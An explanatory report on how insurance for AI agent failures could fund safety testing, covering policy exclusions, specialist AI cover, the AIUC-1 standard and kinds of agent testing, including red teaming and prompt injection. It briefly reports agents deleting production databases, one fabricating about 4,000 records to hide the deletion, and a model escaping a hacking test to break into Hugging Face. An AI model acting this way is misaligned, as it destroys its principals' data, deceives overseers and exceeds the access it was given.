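# Insurance for AI Agent Failures as a Source of Money for Safety Testing

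## How could insurance pay for the testing of AI agents?

Insurance for AI agents covers losses caused when an agent does something its owner did not want. An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, then plans and acts with little or no human oversight. Agents can answer customers, issue refunds, edit software and move money. Most run on a general model from a foundation model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The business that uses an agent, either internally or with its customers, is called the deployer.

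Insurers and startups have begun to sell insurance against losses from AI agent failures, and some require audits and technical tests before offering a policy. This market could therefore fund safety testing. One startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells both certification and insurance, and its staff wrote or co-wrote much of the most detailed literature, so its claims need to be checked against independent work.

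### A refund nobody authorised

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The reply stated that a traveller could fly first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the refund and did not get it. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The March 2026 guidance from Britain's competition authority, as summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), also holds businesses responsible for what their AI agents do, even if someone else designed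 or supplied the agents.

Air Canada's chatbot could only talk to customers, and its mistake led to a bill of C$812, which is too small for anyone to insure against. But an agent that controls a retailer's refund system could misread the returns policy and approve thousands of refunds over a weekend. In The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, gives the milder example of a retailer that buys insurance in case its chatbot misinforms customers about returns.

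Suppose the retailer has a one-in-ten chance each year of a refund failure that costs $100,000. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year. The premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher than that because the insurer must pay staff and hold capital for years when claims are high. If the premium is $12,000, the retailer accepts because it can plan for a fixed $12,000 a year more easily than for an occasional $100,000 loss.

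The insurer can take on the customer's risk because it pools many such risks. With ten customers, it expects one claim a year, but the chance of two or more is about 26%, and ten premiums do not cover two claims. With ten thousand customers, it expects a thousand claims, and the chance of 1,100 or more is below one in a thousand. This depends on the failures being independent. If all ten thousand agents run on one model and a faulty update breaks them in the same week, the insurer owes $1 billion but has collected $120 million in premiums.

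Insurers protect themselves with the wording of the policy. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $250,000 and a weekend of refunds costs $400,000, the retailer must cover the remaining $150,000. An exclusion is a kind of loss the policy doesn't cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an AIUC-led report with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, recommends that insurers exclude losses that start with a failure at the model provider. It says an insurer cannot enforce this exclusion without logs that show where the failure began.

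An insurance policy usually involves several firms. The insurer, or carrier, issues the policy and pays the claims. A reinsurer insures the insurer, and a broker finds cover for the customer. A managing general agent (MGA) underwrites policies backed by an insurer's capital, which means it decides whether to insure an applicant, on what conditions and at what price. AIUC's founders chose to make it an MGA. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC, that insurers would pay the company according to their profit on the policies. Large losses would therefore reduce or eliminate its income.

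### Why an insurer would want a test

If half the retailers have agents with a 2% chance of the $100,000 loss and half have agents with an 18% chance, the average is still 10%, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart still charges everyone $12,000. Many of the low-risk retailers, whose expected loss is $2,000, decline to buy at that price. The high-risk retailers, whose expected loss is $18,000, buy gladly, and the insurer loses an average of $6,000 a year on each. This is adverse selection, which the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* of the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines as the tendency of people with a higher than average probability of loss to seek more cover than others. A test that separates the two groups lets the insurer charge each a price that matches its risk.

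Insured companies have less reason to prevent losses that their insurer will pay for, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a test and the repairs that follow cost $5,000 and cut a careless retailer's risk from 18% to 2%. An uninsured retailer would save $16,000 a year in expected losses, so it should buy the test. A fully insured retailer with a fixed premium would save nothing, because the whole $16,000 would go to the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual remedies, which include leaving part of each loss with the customer, setting the premium by individual risk, monitoring the customer, and refusing to cover anyone who does not meet a safety standard. Trout works at AIUC, but AIUC did not fund that research.

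### From harm to a paid test

An AI agent's failure costs a business money, either directly or through a claim for damages, so businesses want insurance against it. Before selling a policy, the insurer asks for evidence that the agent is safe, and the applicant pays to produce that evidence.

The simpler case is a direct loss to the business using the agent. Trout and colleagues give the example of a coding agent from the software company Replit that, despite instructions to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and made up about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Harm to outsiders costs the business nothing unless the law makes it pay. In comments to a California policy group, Weil and Arnold (2025) wrote that without liability, insurance probably will not make AI companies bear the costs they create.

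Large customers can also create demand for insurance, even without pressure from the courts. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how a small AI vendor needs insurance to win large customers' contracts, and must adopt the insurer's required safeguards to get it. The paper also cites a Geneva Association survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted cover designed for generative AI and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers are only a rough guide to what businesses will buy.

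The weak point in this arrangement seems to be the insurer's demand for evidence. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning older policies that don't mention AI or account for it in their prices. A business with silent cover already has some protection, and its insurer may never have asked about its agents. Even insurers that do ask have reasons not to ask too much. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect brokers and clients to press for light assessments, and insurers to agree for fear of losing customers to competitors.

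Finally, if the evidence an insurer requires costs more than the cover is worth, a business will go uninsured or find an insurer that requires less.

### Four ways money can reach testing

The most visible route is an audit that applicants buy to qualify for insurance. AIUC's customers are mainly companies that build agents. They pay yearly for a certificate against its own standard, AIUC-1, and commit to quarterly technical tests. When the podcast host guessed that the price was in five or six figures, Kvist called the range broadly correct. No retailer with an expected loss of $10,000 would pay that for insurance alone, but a vendor might if the certificate wins it a contract with a bank. The applicant pays for the audit and gains sales as well as cover, its customers get a report they did not have to commission, and the insurer gets information. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI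 Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends licensed independent verifiers, working to auditable standards, to remove guesswork from underwriting.

However, an auditor who depends on the applicant's fee has a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to schemes in which developers choose and pay their own certifiers, and proposes compulsory insurance as part of the solution. When the podcast's host compared AIUC to the credit rating agencies before 2008, Kvist answered that those agencies lost nothing directly when their ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC's income would depend on claims.

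Money also goes to testing when a customer repairs its agent to earn a lower premium. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Kvist compared this to airbags and anti-lock brakes, and said he expected agents that pass the AIUC-1 audit to get better terms. The customer pays for the engineering work and the retest, and gets the discount. The insurer gets fewer claims, and people who deal with the agent suffer fewer mistakes. The discount has to be large enough to justify the work. In the retailer's case, 10% off a $12,000 premium saves $1,200 a year towards a $5,000 job, while a premium that fell as much as the risk did would repay the job several times over.

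Such repairs can greatly reduce failures, according to AIUC's account of its own customers. Kvist said that a first round of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) sometimes finds a 25% failure rate on certain kinds of attack, and that these rates often fall by 90% after fixes such as output filters. Those customers were working towards a certificate, so the figures do not show that a discount alone would have persuaded them to make the fixes.

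An insurer can also spend its own money on loss control, the work of making customers' losses rarer or smaller. Trout and colleagues want insurers to help customers with repairs and to monitor customers' safeguards through the model providers. Cyber insurers are already moving towards similar work, active surveillance and security partnerships, as AI shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack on it, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The insurer pays for loss control out of premiums and keeps the savings on claims, while the customer gets a safer agent without a separate bill. In the retailer's case, the insurer would spend $5,000 to save $16,000. But most policies run for a year, and the customer can take its repaired agent to a competitor at renewal, so an insurer has little reason to fund work that pays off slowly.

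Research bodies that insurers fund jointly are well suited to slow work of this kind. US insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical fire hazards, and Trout and colleagues want a comparable body to study the risks that AI agents pose collectively. Insurers would pay for it and recover the money from premiums. Everyone who uses or encounters an agent would benefit, insured or not, and so would insurers that contributed nothing. An insurer is therefore unlikely to fund the research alone, since one with a tenth of the market would bear the whole cost and receive only about a tenth of the savings. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, illustrates the converse with fire: a company that insures a whole street takes into account the protection that a brick wall gives the neighbours, which a homeowner ignores.

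### The flywheel and the objection to it

AIUC's founders call their version of this an "incentive flywheel", in which a standard lists the safeguards an agent should have, auditors check for them, and insurers use the results to decide whom to cover and at what price. Companies meet the standard to get coverage and lower its price, while insurers, who pay when agents fail, fund better standards and audits.

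*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will set premiums by crude measures such as a firm's size and industry, because most insurers lack the expertise to judge each firm's AI systems and competing insurers will not spend the money to do it. On this view, firms will learn that investing in safety is unlikely to lower their premiums, and insurance will help them pay for lawsuits without making AI safer.

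### What counts as meaningful testing

Not every test that involves an insurer adds to safety. In this report, testing is meaningful if it would not have happened without the insurer, can change a deployment decision, and bears on serious harm.

The uninsured retailer already had every reason to buy the $5,000 test, so an insurer that demanded it would have added nothing. Trout bases his 2025 article on this kind of comparison with a world without insurance. Insurers have what he calls a net regulatory effect only when their efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates, measured against what markets, liability and self-interest would have done without them. This effect can be greatest where a firm's own incentives are weak. A startup with $1 million in assets and an agent that could do $20 million of damage is judgment-proof for the other $19 million, meaning that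 it cannot pay that part and so is not deterred by the threat of owing it. Testing that an insurer requires from such a firm is more likely to be testing the firm would not otherwise have done.

A deployment decision is a choice to launch an agent, hold it back, narrow its powers or withdraw it. An applicant will rarely change such a decision after filling in a form about whether it does red teaming, but it might after a performance evaluation, which measures how often a system fails under the conditions it will meet in use. If the retailer learned that its agent wrongly approves 3% of refund requests, it could cap the sums the agent may approve or have a person review its approvals. Kvist describes AIUC's audit reports as material for deciding whether to deploy, a decision he leaves to the customer.

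Serious harm means death or injury, financial loss large enough to ruin a business or its customers, or damage that spreads to people who never dealt with the agent. Most refund errors are much less serious. People who buy agents do not always want tests for serious harm, as AIUC found when it consulted more than 500 people about its standard. Kvist recalled little disagreement over most topics, such as data protection, but people disagreed about testing for harm to society at large, such as whether a product would let its users mount cyberattacks on a far greater scale. AIUC kept such checks in the standard, although Kvist said a company deploying the product might think them "a little bit overkill".

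## What can a company insure against when an AI agent fails?

Whether insurance pays for an AI agent's failure depends on the type of policy a company holds and when the insurer last changed its wording. At the end of 2026, much of the available cover is unintended. Many insurers have sought permission to remove it, while a smaller group sells policies that explicitly cover AI losses and charges for that cover.

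### Cover by accident

Most businesses already hold several policies that could apply. Commercial general liability insurance covers outsiders' claims for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in a firm's work. Cyber insurance covers ransom payments, lost business, system repairs and legal costs after a security failure. Until recently few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers had to treat an AI error like any other. If an accountant's AI agent put a wrong figure in a tax return, the E&O insurer would owe the same as if an employee had typed it.

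Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover in March 2026. They credit the figure to a fact sheet from the insurance broker Aon, but their bibliography says the fact sheet was accessed in December 2025, three months earlier. This makes the figure less reliable than it looks, and it is best read as a broker's judgement that nearly all the exposure was silent. Other evidence supports that judgement. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The trade association for the Lloyd's of London insurance market surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI and often could not tell whether a customer used it at all.

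Silent cover still leaves a company with many gaps in its insurance. CSIS reproduces a 2025 analysis, adapted from Aon's work, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marks cover as available in 13, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. This is compatible with the 90% estimate, because a company may need only one policy to cover a risk. If a company is accused of discrimination because of its AI hiring tool, it can claim on its employment practices policy, even though its cyber policy would not pay. But some AI risks have no policy that covers them, and others need a specialist policy that most companies don't buy.

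### Taking AI out of standard policies

An insurer can end silent cover with an endorsement, a page that amends a standard policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, is the main source of endorsements in the United States, and most general liability insurers there build their policies on its wording. ISO published six generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). From January 2026, insurers could attach them to policies.

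The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. The Big "I", a US association of insurance agents, gives the full wording in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition covers almost every AI agent, since agents run on such models. Trout and colleagues consider it workable for an exclusion, but point out that it groups systems that answer one request at a time with agents that carry out long plans by themselves. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

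The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own exclusion, known in the industry as an "absolute" exclusion, which is much broader than ISO's. The table compares it with the three main ISO forms, using Verisk's descriptions from *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) and CSIS's account of the Berkley wording. The examples are illustrative.

| Wording | What it removes | Example of a loss without cover |
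|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | An agent that controls a loading door injures a visitor |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, under the cover for products sold and work completed | A shelf built to an AI-written design collapses after the builder has left |
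| W.R. Berkley's exclusion | Any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it | A client sues a consultant over bad advice and alleges that AI wrote it |

All three ISO forms depend on the phrase "arising out of", which does not specify how much of the loss AI must have caused. Rosanes quotes Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, warning that a builder could use AI for a single estimate, do the rest of the job without it, and still lose cover for a later claim. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts a new generation of disputes over how far the exclusions reach. Berkley's wording goes further, since the insurer can invoke it if a plaintiff only alleges that AI was involved, so a defendant could lose its cover over an allegation that turns out to be false.

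Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine have also filed AI exclusions. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of such filings by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the 2,369 figure, but that figure counts filing records rather than policies, so it doesn't support the headline. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. More than 60 insurance groups have filed, and *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) notes that not all of them have put the exclusions into effect.

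State regulators have mostly allowed the exclusions. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that they had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. In Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, presenters from the research firm Insuraviews put approvals at just over 41% and refusals below 1%, so most of the remaining filings were probably still pending. The approval rates may also differ because they cover different insurers and dates.

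Competition might be a bigger obstacle to broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that broad exclusions could make a policy less attractive now that AI is part of almost every business operation, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. But Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, argued that without exclusions underwriters might refuse some customers. Brokers dislike the broadest exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

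Companies that lose cover for AI losses can't easily replace it. When ISO took cyber losses out of general liability policies, customers could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that there is no equivalent "admitted" AI product, meaning one sold by an insurer licensed in the customer's state. Instead of excluding AI losses, some insurers set a sub-limit, which is a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss. A cyber policy with a $5 million limit might pay no more than $250,000 for losses caused by AI.

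An exclusion does not by itself encourage safety testing. An insurer that excludes agent failures has no more reason to examine a customer's agent than one that doesn't know the customer uses an agent. Exclusions could help indirectly, by sending customers to insurers that do examine agents. Trout and colleagues cite a prediction by Munich Re's head of AI insurance that companies will want to buy back the excluded cover. Munich Re sells such cover, so it would benefit if they did.

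### How cyber insurers changed their wording

Most cyber insurers took a different approach in the second half of 2026, clarifying how existing policies apply to AI and adding few exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which drew on interviews with eight executives and with analysts. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said customers wanted AI risks inside broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover. In September, Beazley launched a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related cyber attacks, described in Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

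These clarifications help most when AI makes a familiar kind of attack easier. Losses caused by a company's own agent are a harder case, because most cyber policies require a security event, such as an intruder entering a system or an employee stealing data. But an agent may cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent instead exploits one and exposes sensitive data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance firm Armilla, said cyber policies would "absolutely" cover some losses caused by agents, but he saw cases without a conventional attacker as harder.

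In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the victim, this resembles an ordinary break-in, although its insurer might ask whether an AI system counts as an attacker. The agent's owner may not be covered for what a rogue agent does if its cyber or technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy defines "user" as an employee or contractor. According to CSIS, a review of the incident with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define the word.

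Claims Journal reports that some insurers are considering narrower exclusions, one for losses that a shared model causes at many companies at once and another for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. The second would matter to the retailer whose agent approves thousands of refunds over a weekend. The agent uses authority the retailer gave it and nobody breaks into the retailer's systems, so a cyber insurer could treat the loss as a bad business decision.

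Even insurers find it hard to say which policy covers an AI loss. In September AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, and the consultancy S-RM published four scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach involving AI, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), their report states that each scenario involves different policies but does not name them. A customer who buys every policy from one insurer has only that company to argue with, but if the policies come from different insurers, each can claim that another should pay.

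### Policies that name AI losses

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly includes AI losses, with a price set for that risk. Some insurers add it to an existing policy by endorsement, and others sell it separately. These products differ most in what has to happen before the insurer pays.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, works like a performance guarantee. The customer and Munich Re agree on a measure, such as an accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the AI system does worse than the agreed level. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and then insured it this way. Because the trigger is measurable, the parties have less room to argue about whether AI caused the loss. This type of insurance is better suited to a system that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision than to an agent with varied tasks.

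Armilla sells separate policies for AI systems that underperform, hallucinate (give false information as if it were true), make other errors or break regulations. It is a managing general agent backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate syndicates at Lloyd's. Its policies cover up to $25 million per customer.

AIUC, also a managing general agent, offers up to $50 million in coverage per customer. Its named customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. Of these products, AIUC's policies are the most explicitly linked to repeated testing, through its certificate and quarterly tests.

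Testudo launched its policy in January 2026 with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as partners. It covers litigation for medium and large businesses that use generative AI. The cover is "claims-made", which means the policy must be in force when someone makes a claim, even if the AI made its mistake earlier. A company that cancels after a quiet year may therefore have no cover for a mistake that comes to light the following year. Because the policy is designed for lawsuits, it is a poor fit for a retailer whose agent wastes the retailer's own money.

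Large, established insurers have entered this market mainly by adding endorsements to existing policies. AXA XL added one to its cyber policy in October 2024, covering corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those using third-party services such as ChatGPT. Most businesses build their agents on someone else's model, so this condition excludes many of the companies that need cover. CFC, a specialist insurer, went further in June 2026 and wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI before it will cover them, although their answers are weaker evidence than a test of the agent.

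In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted a policy for claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property, misused a person's likeness or damaged a reputation. There is no sign that the policy also covers an agent's actions.

Coverage limits are low for a large company. Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues put the top of the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues think the largest business deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher, which would mean $500 million to $5 billion. They also describe current products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. AIUC has an interest in a larger market, but CSIS, which does not sell insurance, also calls the products "boutique". Individual buyers can sometimes get higher limits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging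 AI risks through Aon. A small software company would have little use for a limit that high. Because $25 million is plenty for many ordinary agent failures, the policy's wording matters more than the limit for smaller businesses.

### Who pays for a deleted database?

Suppose a small software firm uses a coding agent to maintain a client's online shop. The firm tells the agent to tidy up old files, and the agent deletes the shop's order database. The client spends $150,000 rebuilding it, loses $450,000 in sales, and demands $600,000 from the firm. Replit's agent did something similar in 2025. Trout and colleagues cite a second case, from April 2026, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a company's entire database.

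The firm has general liability, E&O and cyber policies, each with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible, the part of a claim that the firm pays first. None of them mentions AI. The general liability policy is unlikely to cover the loss, because ISO removed losses of electronic data from its standard wording during the 2000s and 2010s. The cyber insurer may refuse to pay because nobody broke in and the agent used a password the firm had given it. The E&O policy fits best, since the client lost money through a mistake in the firm's work. If the firm is legally responsible, it pays $25,000 and its E&O insurer pays $575,000, even though the insurer may never have known the firm used an agent.

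Now suppose the firm renews its policies and the insurers add exclusions. ISO's form on the general liability policy makes no difference, as that policy would not have paid anyway. But an exclusion like Berkley's on the E&O policy leaves the firm owing the full $600,000. If it has only $200,000, the client bears the other $400,000 unless it has insurance of its own. The firm could try to recover money from the model's supplier, but the supplier's terms may limit this. For example, the standard business terms limit OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a firm that paid $20,000 in that time could recover at most $20,000. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through E&O policies as well as general liability, and that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover.

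If the firm also buys affirmative cover, whether it pays depends on what triggers the policy. A policy like Armilla's, for AI that underperforms or makes errors, looks like the closest match. If it covers an agent's actions as well as its answers, and the deductible is again $25,000, the insurers behind it would pay $575,000. A litigation policy like Testudo's could pay if the client brings a claim while the policy is in force. AXA XL's endorsement probably would not pay, because the firm relies on someone else's model and the endorsement does not list the deletion among its covered losses.

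A performance guarantee could leave the firm to cover the whole loss. Suppose the insurer has promised to pay if the agent completes fewer than 99% of its tasks correctly. Over the year, the agent carries out 10,000 tasks and has 50 failures, including the deletion. Its 99.5% success rate is above the target, so the insurer owes nothing for the $600,000 mistake.

A policy that covers destructive actions may still exclude failures that begin with the model provider. The firm and its insurer would then need the agent's logs to establish whether the model misread a clear instruction or the firm gave the agent access it should not have had.

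## What testing do insurers ask for before they cover an agent?

Before an insurer sells a policy that covers an agent's destructive actions, it has to judge how likely those actions are. The cheapest way is to send the applicant a questionnaire, but Trout and colleagues warn that applicants often give wrong answers, by mistake or on purpose, and that a yearly form soon goes out of date. AIUC asks for more. To earn its AIUC-1 certificate, a company must pass an audit and let AIUC attack the working agent.

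### What the standard requires

A certificate applies to a particular agent, so a company with ten agents may have certified only one. The company completes a scoping questionnaire with its auditor to settle which requirements apply, according to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide from the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint. An internal agent with little access to data has to meet fewer requirements than one that serves customers and reads sensitive records. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to assess agents against the standard, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.

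The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains. Only six of the requirements are for third-party testing. AIUC included the text with its *Response to Consultation*, which comments on draft AI guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Third-party tests | What those tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | |
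| Security | 10 | 1 | Attacks, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, and other risks specific to the agent |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Hallucinations and tool calls (the agent's use of other software, such as a payment system) |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | |
| Society | 2 | 0 | |

Most requirements are one sentence long, followed by controls that a company should have and others that it may add. For example, requirement D001 reads "Implement safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs." Under it, a company should check facts or flag doubtful answers, and should validate sources, such as by requiring citations. It may also display confidence levels. An agent with all these safeguards could still be wrong often, so D002 requires outside experts to test for hallucinations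 at least every three months.

D003 and D004 pair safeguards with tests in the same way for tool calls. They matter most to the retailer whose agent could approve thousands of refunds over a weekend. The controls a company should have under D003 include limits on the rate and value of transactions, and under D004 outside testers try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional, so an agent that pays refunds with no human check can still earn a certificate.

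The Society domain is much weaker. F002 reads "Implement or document guardrails to prevent AI-enabled catastrophic system misuse" and names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The one control a company should have is a set of test results from the foundation model developer. F001, on cyberattacks, works the same way. These requirements fund no new testing, because the company only has to collect results that already exist. Relying on the model developer is reasonable, since a firm that sells refund agents can hardly run its own bioweapons tests. However, AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a deployment has adequate controls.

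The July release also has two requirements, useful mainly for coding agents, that do not appear in CompliancePoint's list of an earlier version. A008 deals with leaked credentials, such as a password an agent writes into a program file. B010 deals with insecure code, and its controls include checking that a software package exists before the agent adds it to a program. An agent deleting a client's database comes under B006 and D003 instead, which restrict what an agent can do.

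### From first meeting to certificate

After scoping, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help the company close them, according to Schellman. AIUC then tests the agent for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Finally, the auditor carries out the full audit. Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, while CompliancePoint estimates five to ten weeks for those that already have AI governance in place.

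*AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from another audit firm, Sensiba, describes an auditor who does more to find the gaps, but the process ends the same way. The company fixes the faults that testing finds, the auditor sends its report to AIUC, and AIUC issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a narrower role for the British certification body, which audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

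The test library holds more than 5,000 attack scenarios, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. Many are variants of one attack, such as the same hidden instruction in several languages, so the total is a poor measure of how well the tests suit a given agent. Voice agents and coding agents have different weaknesses, so 5,000 scenarios written for one might miss the worst failures of the other.

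An insurer has good reason to let applicants fix faults, since a repaired agent should produce fewer claims. Trout and colleagues recommend two audit rounds with time for repairs in between, followed by higher premiums or non-renewal for customers who don't fix the faults. The second round has to include attacks the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise, a developer could block the exact phrases that worked in the first round without fixing the underlying weakness.

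A certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails a retest, and no grace period for repairs. Trout and colleagues point out that falling out of compliance with a standard can give an insurer contractual grounds to refuse a claim. A company whose agent failed a test in May and deleted a database in June might therefore end up disputing with its insurer whether it was still covered.

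### What different tests can show

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of technical test that an underwriter can use. Each answers a different question about the retailer's refund agent.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that produces comparable scores across models and over time. It helps an underwriter sort applications and spot trends, but it is a poor guide to a particular deployment. If two retailers build agents on the same model, the model's benchmark score is the same for both, even if one agent can refund at most $50 and the other can refund $50,000.

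In a performance evaluation, testers might give the retailer's own agent 500 typical refund requests and count the wrong approvals. This produces a failure rate, which is what an insurer most wants to know, but a small sample leaves that rate uncertain. If the agent makes no mistakes in 500 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At 100,000 requests a year, that would be 600 wrong refunds. Even 5,000 trials would have only about a 5% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

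Red teaming shows how bad a failure could get. A red team might try to persuade a retailer's agent to pay refunds on goods nobody bought, then see how much money the team can extract. Trout and colleagues want these attacks to run over long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request in the first message is often less firm by the tenth. The results don't give the probability of a loss, because even if 25% of attacks succeed, the retailer's losses still depend on how many people attack it. A red team that finds no weakness may also have missed one.

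The fourth method, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, is to inject faults into a system of several agents. Suppose one agent reads each refund request, another checks it against the returns policy and a third pays the customer. Testers could make the policy agent approve everything, then watch whether the payment agent stops, raises an alarm or keeps paying. This shows whether an error spreads through the retailer's own system, but not what would happen if a fault at the model provider hit thousands of retailers at once.

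AIUC-1's third-party tests are mostly performance evaluations and red teaming. None of the six requirements mentions fault injection, although a company could add it to its own list of risks. In broader advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended that recurring tests cover interactions between agents and recovery from failures.

The quality of any of these tests also depends on how much access the tester has. A tester who can only send messages to the refund agent will learn less than one who can also read its instructions, permissions and logs. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers offer meaningfully lower premiums to applicants who allow deeper access.

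### Which certificates require a measured pass?

Trout and colleagues describe a performance-based standard as one in which certification depends on test scores. In their example, an auditor measures how far a car takes to stop instead of checking that it has brakes. They compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, certifies how an organisation manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, focuses on cybersecurity.

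| Standard | Does it offer a certificate? | Does it require a minimum test score? | How does it treat hallucinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Yes | No, it requires testing but sets no score | It doesn't mention them, but requires companies to define their own checks |
| NIST framework | No | No, it recommends testing | It names the risk and recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Yes | No, it requires testing but sets no score | A general control covers invalid outputs |
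| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes, in quarterly tests | It prescribes safeguards and third-party tests |

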